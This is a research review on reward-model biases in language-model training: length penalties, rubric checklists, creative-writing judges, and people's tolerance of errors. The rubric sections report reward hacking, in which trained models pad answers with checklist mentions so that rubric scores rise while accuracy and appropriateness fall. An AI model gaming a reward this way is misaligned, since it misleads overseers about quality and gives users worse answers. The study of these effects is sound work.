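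Grading with a rubric may reduce the effect of answer length on scores. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then grade all the answers against the official scoring guidance. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Taken alone, these correlations would suggest a strong length bias.

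But one of the two models wrote answers of around 230 characters and the other around 520, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. At the highest setting for reasoning effort, the terse model beat the wordy one by 0.055. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, the longer answer usually covers more of the rubric, but a wordy style doesn't raise the score. The two models differ in other ways too, though, so the terse one could have been better at the exams and lost some of that advantage to a length bias. Testing rewritten answers is meant to remove this ambiguity.

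No human marked these answers. Exam questions with an official answer are also easier to grade by rubric than requests for advice. Lin found that the official answer mattered most. On twelve of the questions, the judges agreed just as well when they had the official answer without the detailed criteria. When he removed the official answer too, they agreed less and gave higher marks. He did not report whether they also began to favor longer answers, so the experiment can't show whether the rubric removed a length bias or these judges never had one.

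## Length penalties and checklists in training: what models learn instead

Training can amplify even a slight preference for length, just as it amplified the majority's preference between the two sleep answers. Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally good answers only 0.1 points higher, which corresponds to a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. If a language model starts out equally likely to write either answer, and the weight $\beta$ on the penalty for drift is 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by

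$$e^{0.1/0.02} = e^{5} \approx 148$$

and writes it more than 99% of the time. Actual training runs stop well short of this limit, but they head towards it. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues cite studies from 2024 that found wordier models after both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization. An obvious remedy is to deduct points for length.

### What a length penalty changed

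Lamparth and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model by Meta. The scores $r$ came from the Skywork reward model that had stood out in Land and Bikel's audit. The researchers subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens:

$$\text{reward} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens in the answer}}{100}$$

The experiment used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs at each. The runs at 0 had no length penalty and served as controls. At 8, cutting 30 tokens from an answer gains it 2.4 points, so it can beat a fuller answer that the reward model scores 2 points higher. A 2-point lead would normally give the fuller answer an 88% chance of being preferred.

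| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions, which the model answered in its own words. It also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

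The length penalty shortened the answers, and multiple-choice scores showed no problem. But at the highest setting, accuracy on open questions was 15 points lower than without a penalty, and stated confidence was 4 points higher. Correct answers also came with higher confidence than wrong ones only about 65% of the time, compared with 72% without the penalty. At the middle setting, the changes were smaller and could be due to chance.

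Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When developers suppress one feature that raises the score, training strengthens others that also raise it. In this case, they explain, hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models also already tend to give lower scores to answers that admit doubt.

The fall in accuracy is better established than the explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because the model gave more wrong answers rather than bolder claims, and the researchers did not test whether the trained model was exploiting a preference for confidence. The penalty may simply have been too strong for a small model. Its effect also varied a lot, and at the highest setting the uncertainty range for accuracy was 29% to 52%. The training runs capped answers at 256 tokens, which may be why training without a penalty added only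 12 tokens.

A length penalty could also make a model flatter users more. The researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training runs, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned an answer when a user questioned it.

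### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Developers often check a correction to a reward model by having the model score a fixed set of answers before and after the change. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no metric computed from those scores can reliably show whether the correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or did harm. This holds even if the test-maker knows the true quality of every answer.

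A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose a reward model adds up three features of an answer, namely length, confident tone and correctness, and a correction deletes length from the sum. Put each feature on a scale where its standard deviation is 1 in the answers the language model writes before training. Deleting length then changes the average of either other feature after training by

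$$-\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and that feature in those same answers. While length earned points, training also raised whatever tended to accompany it, and the correction takes that side effect away.

When $\beta = 1$, the correction raises correctness by 0.5 if a language model writes longer answers when it is wrong and the correlation between length and correctness is −0.5. If another model writes more when it knows more, with a correlation of +0.5, the correction lowers its correctness by 0.5. The test scores are the same in both cases because neither model wrote the answers in the test set.

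Test scores still have some value, even though the proof establishes that such cases exist. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.61 with how well models performed after reinforcement learning. A developer who uses that score to choose between reward models will do better than chance, but can still pick a bad one.

They also found the problem in a published correction, which subtracts from each score the amount predicted from length alone. When all answers were pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model that picks the best of 64 answers to one request compares only those 64. Within such groups, all four of the newer reward models favored shorter answers to general requests after the correction. On school mathematics, they favored longer answers,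 and the accuracy of one model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar training methods. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. One of these was by Fein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey. Their repair still improved results for four of the five reward models. Another twelve works reported better answers after optimization but gave too little information about what else had changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure quality after optimization. None of the 30 reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. Many of the corrections may still work, since the standard is demanding. The researchers recommend testing at least two starting models, but used only one in their own training experiment.

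### Checklists that reward mentioning things

With a rubric, developers can write down what matters instead of leaving a reward model to infer it. Most rubric items ask whether something is present, however, and long answers have more room for things to be present. Here is an invented checklist for the question "My knee hurts after running. What should I do?", with one point per item:

| Item | Short answer | Long answer |
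|---|---|---|
| Advises a break from running | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions ice | 1 | 1 |
| Says to see a clinician if the knee can't bear weight | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves out irrelevant material | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions a gradual return to running | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions strengthening exercises | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions stretching | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions shoes | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions running surfaces | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions warming up | 0 | 1 |
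| **Total** | **4** | **8** |

The long answer wins easily even though it omits the warning that might matter most. On nine of the items, an extra sentence can only help the score. Once an answer has lost the point for irrelevant material, further padding doesn't lower its score. False advice about shoes doesn't lower it either, because no item covers whether the advice is true.

Real rubrics can be just as lopsided. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 items from medical rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on such rubrics, its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They did not train it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written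 rubrics in which about 76% of the weight rewards presence, but its answers there also grew, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

Three strong judge models then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score while getting worse at what the score was meant to measure.

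The comparison was not fully neutral about length. Under the instructions for judging without a rubric, the judge had to rate conciseness separately and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No patients or doctors compared the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the link between presence items and length as a correlation, and they trained only once in each setting. As answers met more of the presence items, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the longer answers seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

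A less accurate grader makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers, medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times under a more accurate one. Late in the GPT-4o-mini run, all three strong judges rejected about 65% of the criteria that it had newly marked as met.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much a grader's verdict depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 deleted that content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met. Imperfect deletions could explain some of the retained credit, but probably not most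 of it. A model trained with such a grader can earn points by mentioning related topics without including the required content.

### Does shortening the answers help?

In September 2026, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separated length from another possible culprit, the way rubrics add up points. The study scored medical answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or lies buried in text. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, in several ways:

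| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum of the items | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum of the items, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the same items | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Redesigned rubric (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

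Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point.

The redesigned rubric, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every item in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the knee example, suppose the first four items form one group and the last six another. The long answer loses its points for rest and ice because it lacks the warning, so its total falls from 8 to 6. The short answer keeps its 4. The long answer still scores higher because points from one group can make up for failing another.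 The researchers give the same reason for ProRubric's remaining weakness. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric were three times as long as the original model's and scored 17 points lower on appropriateness.

The study concludes that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". The table partly supports this, since changing how the items were combined raised appropriateness by 9 to 11 points while answers stayed around 10,000 characters. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so the test is weak evidence of what would happen at 3,000 characters. A stronger penalty for drift reduced length to 4,100 characters and brought appropriateness back up to 49.3, but removed about two thirds of the gain in coverage.

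The grouping itself probably doesn't matter much either. In medicine, a grader that read the whole original checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. Both methods seem to have helped because no item earned points entirely on its own. Mahmoud and colleagues instead blame missing criteria, and the same study offers some support for that view. When the researchers kept the sum but added one item asking the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. The researchers give this result less weight because the new item resembles what the physicians' criteria test.

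The size of the loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28 points when judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table and agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another. It fell by only 8 points when the judge came from the same family as the training grader. The effect also varied by subject, and the researchers don't know why. On a simpler measure of appropriateness, training on the sum lowered scores in medicine, science and general dialogue but raised them by 16 points in writing.

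### Over-answering simple requests

A medical question may need a long answer, but a question about the capital of Australia doesn't. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, January 2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark of 304 requests for which a very short answer is enough. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact and 118 for one line of code. The other 60 are too vague or empty to answer, such as "help" or a string of random letters, so the right reply is a brief question or acknowledgment.

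For each request, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. The score is the number of characters beyond it:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{length of the answer} - \text{length of the shortest answer})$$

If the shortest answer is "Canberra" (8 characters), then "The capital of Australia is Canberra." (37 characters) has an excess of 29 characters. The benchmark takes the median excess for each of the three kinds of request and averages the medians, so a few very long answers can't dominate the result.

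The typical excess length of responses varied about tenfold across 76 models. Models often added unnecessary text when a request was vague, and surrounded single lines of code with explanation and formatting. The variation suggests that developers have a good deal of control over excess length, but it doesn't show that preference training caused it, because the models differ in many other ways.

A low YapBench score isn't always good. The benchmark deliberately leaves correctness to other tests, so a wrong one-word answer can have no excess. The researchers also decided among themselves what counts as sufficient, but some users may prefer a full sentence to a single word, and a beginner may want to know what a line of code does before running it.

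### Checks for developers

Developers can detect some problems before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the original model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. These results give developers good reason to expect training to produce padded answers. Fan and Yoon's deletion test checks the grader in a similar way.

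Other problems appear only once a model optimizes the reward. To test for them, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run with the corrected reward, or generating many answers and keeping the one that scores highest, which takes less compute. The developer does the same with the uncorrected reward and compares the results, ideally for at least two starting models from different families. The comparison needs a measure of quality that is independent of the reward, such as an answer key or a judge that doesn't see the rubric. It should also track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and it can't rule out a shift to features it doesn't track.

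The developer should also report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction. If a correction halves every difference between scores, the ranking of answers and the accuracy on a benchmark stay the same, but training behaves as if the penalty for drift had doubled. When quality falls, the developer can repeat the run with weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed information about quality that length carried.

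Tests of a length correction should include requests that need a long answer as well as simple ones like those in YapBench. If answers to both kinds shrink by the same proportion, the correction has shortened the model's answers without making it better at telling when a user wants detail.

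## Factual and creative answers: how reward models judge writing and how people treat errors

A user can want an answer to be both factual and creative, as with the gift ideas in Wang and colleagues' survey. A woman looking for an unusual present also needs the price to be right. A scoring method could undervalue a good idea or reward a wrong price stated confidently. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, using stories and other creative writing for the first and ordinary questions for the second.

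### Judging writing without errors to spot

Reward models can match many human choices just by detecting mistakes, so a high score on ordinary preference data doesn't show that they recognize good writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by Shuangshuang Ying and colleagues at ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, tests them on pairs in which both texts passed a check for mistakes.

Two writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, and 20 language models wrote five answers to each task. An automated filter discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual mistakes or ignored instructions. Trained annotators then scored answers from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish), with 2 for work that was competent but predictable. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point,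 and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each scoring method agreed with the annotators. Guessing would get 50%.

| Scoring method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models (average of four) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Prompted judge models (average of fourteen) | 55.5 | 52.0 |
| Reasoning reward model RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 50.3 |
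| Reasoning reward model RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Reasoning reward model RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 73.3 |

Across both languages, the standard reward models averaged 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues treat as no better than chance. That is fair for the average, but RM-Mistral-7B got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, far more than luck would explain. Another of the four, AceMath, comes from a mathematics project, so it was unlikely to judge poetry well. There also seems to be a copying error, because AceMath and a larger Skywork model have identical English results in seven of the eight genres. Even if the true English score for one of them were 60%, the overall average would rise only to about 54%.

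The reasoning reward models write an analysis of both texts before they choose. The paper's headline figure for them, 81.8%, is one model's score in one language, and the three models average about 65% across both languages. Two of them, from the same series and of the same size, differ by 25 points in English, so writing out reasons can't fully explain their scores. Among the prompted judges, reasoning gave no consistent advantage. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, agreed with the annotators on 48.1% of the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, agreed on 68.7%.

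Accuracy also varied a lot between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of the pairs of English poems but only 35% of the pairs of English scripts. Some of this variation is noise, since the percentages imply only about 25 pairs of English poems, 23 of English scripts and 11 of Chinese poems. On 11 pairs, random guessing would get at most three or at least eight right nearly a quarter of the time. However, thirteen of the fourteen judges disagreed with the annotators on most of the pairs of English scripts. The judges may share a preference that the annotators didn't have, although a few odd pairs would have affected all of the judges.

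The benchmark isolates creativity less cleanly than its design suggests. The standard deviation of length was about 1,800 for the winning English texts and about 600 for the losing ones, so many pairs must still have differed considerably in length. The benchmark's "creative writing" also includes meeting minutes, product manuals and cover letters. The annotators had separate criteria for each genre but still gave the top mark to creative work, and a person who needs minutes may well prefer the competent, predictable version.

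### Stories that Reddit users liked

Judge models did better on stories that people had written. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others write stories about it. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. To make the votes a fairer guide, the researchers required at least 10 upvotes per story and a difference of at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later story, so it had collected more votes in less time. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

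On 2,480 such pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and other leading judges about 70%. Small open models agreed 58% to 60% of the time. A standard reward model trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%, as did a model trained to name the better story directly. When Fein and colleagues trained the second kind of model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%.

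The judges' better results on Fein and colleagues' stories are fairly easy to explain. Fein and colleagues did not filter out weak stories, and when they read 50 pairs, they found some losing stories confusing or hard to finish. Ying and colleagues had already discarded faulty answers. Fein and colleagues also tried several prompts, some of which told the judge to predict Reddit votes, and kept the one that worked best for each family of models, while Ying and colleagues used one standard prompt. Ying and colleagues' texts are also longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of their pairs, in which the median text is about 2,179 tokens, or some 1,600 English words, while the Reddit stories average 550 words.

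The opposite results for written reasoning are harder to reconcile. LitBench has the cleaner comparison because it trained models on the same votes with and without reasoning. Ying and colleagues compared finished reward models that also differed in their training data and underlying language models. But LitBench tested only one way of teaching a model to reason, imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1, which itself agreed with the votes only 70% of the time when used as a judge.

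The two benchmarks also record different kinds of preference. Ying and colleagues' annotators scored texts against written standards, whereas Reddit voters upvoted what they enjoyed. Written reasons may therefore be more useful for predicting the annotators' scores than for predicting the votes. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tests how well written criteria predict upvotes on the same forum, using AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

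A model that combined 144 criteria scored 0.665. One trained directly on the stories and votes scored 0.79, or about 0.73 after a correction for cues unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues found no such gap when they predicted which stories experts had chosen for best-of lists. On new stories written by language models, the criteria-based model rewarded escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the directly trained model rewarded rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

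This could explain why reasoning helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, but nobody has tested it by training the same reward models on both kinds of label. The difference could also come from the amount of relevant training data. A standard reward model trained on more than 40,000 pairs of stories may not need written reasons, while a model trained on little fiction may benefit more from writing out its reasoning about plot and character.

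### Training a story writer

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained reward models to judge stories. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories that continued a given plot, and the researchers added pairs on which several strong language models agreed. They trained standard and reasoning reward models from the same three base models and tested them on 500 further pairs judged by screenwriters.

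At the largest size, the reasoning version agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time and the standard version 54.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted as judges, reached 60% and 62%. So reasoning again helped where the labels came from experts. But the reasoning version had extra information, because it was first trained to imitate analyses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Li and colleagues then used the reward models to train story writers and had people compare the results on 300 new prompts. People preferred the writer trained with the reasoning reward model to one trained the same way with the standard reward model 62.7% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. The first comparison is more informative about the reward model, since the result against Gemini may also reflect the base model's training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related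 text. It suggests that a better reward model can produce stories that people like better, at least when the task is to continue an outline.

Fein and colleagues got a more modest result when they tested their trained reward model with human readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 premises, and the reward model picked the best and worst of the 64 stories for each premise. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the stories instead, it did no better than chance. What the reward model learned from Reddit therefore carried over to new readers and machine-written stories, but only weakly.

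### What sixty readers said and chose

Reddit votes and screenwriters' judgements don't show what an individual reader wants. For *LiteraryTaste* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 60 readers about their habits, favorite genres and reasons for reading, and had them rate the importance of twelve qualities, such as skillful language or a surprising plot. Each reader then chose between the two passages in 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, amateur stories and machine-written text.

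Readers of the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14. If both passages in a pair are equally popular, this kappa means two readers pick the same one about 57% of the time. A scoring model that matches an individual reader 60% of the time therefore does about as well as another reader would. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that groups of readers consistently valued different features in stories, and no single score could reflect those differences.

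Chung and colleagues conclude that readers' stated tastes were of limited use for predicting their choices. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.8% accuracy, while the best method based on stated tastes reached about 63%. But the 75.8% figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers trained each model for ten rounds, tested it after every round on the same ten choices, and reported the best result. Someone who guessed all ten answers at random, did this ten times, and kept the best score would average about 74%. Picking the best round probably inflated the model's accuracy by less than it would for random guesses, since the rounds weren't independent, but it is hard to tell by how much.

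Two other results largely avoid this problem, and the gap disappears in both. A simple statistical model trained on a reader's own choices got about 62% right. A prompted language model got 61.4% right whether it was given the reader's survey answers or a profile built from 90 of the reader's choices. These figures don't show that a reader's choices are a much better guide than her stated tastes. They also don't show how much the survey contributed, since a model might do nearly as well by predicting what most people like.

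The survey also asked about plots and characters, which a 150-word passage can hardly convey. What readers said they liked sometimes matched the passages they chose when a passage could show the quality in question. For example, in one group of nine readers who made similar choices, all had said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and they tended to choose suspenseful passages.

### Errors that raters miss or forgive

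People's wishes are clearer about facts. Truthfulness was the most common request in PRISM, but ratings and votes have long reflected it only weakly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people preferred answers with a more assertive tone and gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistencies when scoring their overall preference. The tone also affected how they marked errors, so asking raters to look for mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem.

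A year later, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, estimated how much errors reduce an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers in about 5,200 pairs on properties such as clarity and novelty, and count the errors in each answer. They then used the votes to calculate how often an answer would win if it was better than the other on one property and equal on the rest. They did the same with GPT-4-Turbo's own choices as a judge.

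| Advantage over the other answer | Wins with people (%) | Wins with GPT-4-Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9 | 76.2 |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5 | 58.0 |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0 | 50.1 |

Voters barely penalized errors unless they were severe. Comparing voters with GPT-4-Turbo is a little unfair to the voters, because GPT-4-Turbo had identified the errors itself, while voters, like PRISM's participants, may not have noticed them.

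Admitting limits was among the least popular properties for requests as different as advice, general knowledge and creative writing. Refusals and disclaimers also lowered scores in PRISM. Users may still want the truth, since a voter who wants it should choose a correct answer over an admission that the model doesn't know.

For creative writing, voters cared most about novelty and second most about the absence of severe errors.

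### Choosing an answer labeled as false

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) tested whether people forgive errors they know about by pointing the errors out to them. In four experiments, 300 Mechanical Turk workers each made five choices between answers from ChatGPT. In two experiments, both answers had the same text, but one version set true statements in bold and crossed out false ones in gray. In the other two, the question concerned an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about. One answer admitted this, and the other gave false information. Participants learned of this difference from the instructions.

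In one experiment of each kind, participants also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

| Share of choices | Choice only | Choice, then a question about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text over marked text | 60% | 51% |
| False answer over admitted ignorance | 70% | 68% |

The result for marked text is only weak evidence that people don't care about truth. Participants saw both versions together, so they could tell which sentences were false even if they chose the plain version. Some also commented that the plain version looked neater. The experiment did not offer an answer with the false sentences removed, which is presumably what most people who ask for truth would want.

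The preference for false answers over admitted ignorance is harder to dismiss. On average, participants in the version with the follow-up question rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and the importance of it providing information "even if it is incorrect" at 1.25. Yet they chose the false answer 68% of the time. Most apparently understood what they were choosing, since 85% of those who chose the false answer then correctly judged a sentence from it. A reward model trained on choices like these would score the false answer about 0.8 points above the honest one.

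The numbers call for caution, partly because Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues treated five choices by one person as if five people had made them. If each participant had made the same choice all five times, the preference for unmarked text could easily be due to chance, but the preference for false answers probably would not be. The paper's breakdown by gender also swaps the labels for one of the two false-answer experiments. In the other, people with a bachelor's degree chose the false answer 76% of the time, while those with a graduate degree, only about nine people, chose it 16% of the time. Education is unlikely to make that much difference, so some participants may not have read the task carefully.

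They also had no use for the answers. They earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work, and a false account of a recent event could do them no harm beyond a short wait. Someone using the answer to decide whether to travel would have more reason to prefer "I don't know". People who were asked only which response they preferred may have thought a fluent answer was better written.

The researchers also gave ChatGPT the same task, along with the participants' demographic profiles. Without the follow-up question, it chose admitted ignorance in 71% of cases, while people did so in 30%. Together with the Arena results, this suggests that strong judge models may reward truth more consistently than human raters.

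### Which mismatch has better support

The evidence for a mismatch between scores and people's choices is stronger for creative answers. Standard reward models did little better than chance at predicting the choices of both Ying and colleagues' annotators and Alibaba's screenwriters, who worked with different texts and instructions. In LitBench, however, a standard reward model reached 78% accuracy after training on enough readers' votes. The mismatch therefore seems to come more from reward models' training data than from the use of a single score, although disagreement among readers limits how well any single score can predict their choices.

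For factual answers, what people say they want differs from what they reward. The finding that people dislike answers that admit limits is fairly well supported, because it appears in Arena votes, PRISM ratings and the Mechanical Turk experiments. The stronger claim that people prefer answers they know to be false depends on the Mechanical Turk experiments alone. Replacing human raters with judge models might bring scores closer to the stated wish for truth, but it would probably help much less with stories, where the same kind of judge often disagrees with readers.

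## Professional exams and everyday questions: what tests cover and what people ask

In the 2024 survey, specialist problems and API use were the only uses for which most respondents in both language groups preferred professional knowledge to common sense, yet test suites lean toward professional exams. The survey and the tests are hard to compare, because people who want advice and researchers who write tests mean different things by "common sense."

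### Common sense as a kind of answer and as an ability

Someone choosing a leaving present for a colleague may want a common-sense suggestion, meaning something useful, fairly cheap, and not embarrassing to open at work. Researchers use "common sense" to mean the ability to draw the obvious inferences that people leave unsaid. WinoGrande tests this ability with pronoun puzzles, using sentences like "The jar didn't fit on the shelf because it was too tall". *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) classes WinoGrande as a reasoning test, along with a logic test, a collection of exam questions, and Social IQA, which asks how people in short everyday scenes feel or why they act as they do. Social IQA is closer to the request for a present, but the model still picks from fixed options instead of making a suggestion.

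Everyday questions can also require expert knowledge. A woman who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets needs a pharmacist's knowledge, explained in plain language. The survey made people choose between expert knowledge and common sense. If she chose common sense because she disliked jargon, which most raters of the rewritten answers also avoided, a pharmacology exam would still test knowledge she needs. The survey result alone is therefore a poor reason to drop professional exams.

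### The tests in use in 2026

Developers usually publish a table of test scores when they release a model. The table below uses the scores Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, as collected by R&D World (2026).

| Test | What the model has to do | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real open-source software | 95.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 94.1 |
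| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 88.0 |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 88.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 85.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Solve harder software problems | 80.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer expert questions in many academic subjects | 59.0 |

The top two tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, are nearly solved. R&D World notes that Anthropic calls GPQA Diamond saturated and plans to stop reporting it. A test is saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. MMLU reached that point earlier. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) reports that most modern models score close to 90% on it, and that 6.49% of its questions are faulty, rising to 57% in virology. Even a model with perfect knowledge would lose marks on the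 faulty questions, so the last few points mean little.

*RIP classic benchmarks*, from the research organization Epoch AI, describes such tests as text only, easy to grade, quick to complete, and on subjects where human experts did better than models. Epoch AI now considers this design obsolete and suggests relaxing one requirement at a time, for example by adding images or setting longer tasks. Some test-makers have already done so. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis includes practical work tasks, telephone customer service for a telecom company, scientific programming, and physics problems.

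Wang and colleagues' contrast between professional exams and common-sense questions is thus partly out of date. Developers now put more weight on tasks that take many steps, though most of these are still technical or professional. Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, discusses software engineering, knowledge work, vision, memory and life-sciences research, and gives the example of a company that changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day. None of the tests in the table includes a request for a film recommendation or a tactful email to a landlord.

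### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of use. A language model classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and summer 2025, so that no person had to read them. Three topics made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, health and ideas for creative projects, accounted for about 29%. Writing and seeking information each accounted for about 24% by July 2025. Only 4.2% of messages over the period were about programming, while three of the seven tests in the table are about software or technical commands.

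The contrast is real but smaller than those two figures suggest. Tutoring made up 10.2% of messages and mathematical calculation 3%. Including programming, about 17% of messages fairly closely resemble the tasks in mathematics, science and coding tests. A question's topic also doesn't show how much expertise the answer needs. "Does ice reduce pimples?" and a question about chest pain could both count as health advice.

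The sample also misses much technical use. It covers the consumer versions of ChatGPT and leaves out company and university plans, the API, logged-out users, and anyone who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. The share of technical help fell from 12% to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to dedicated coding tools. The 4.2% figure therefore describes what people type into a chat window and is a poor measure of the total demand for code.

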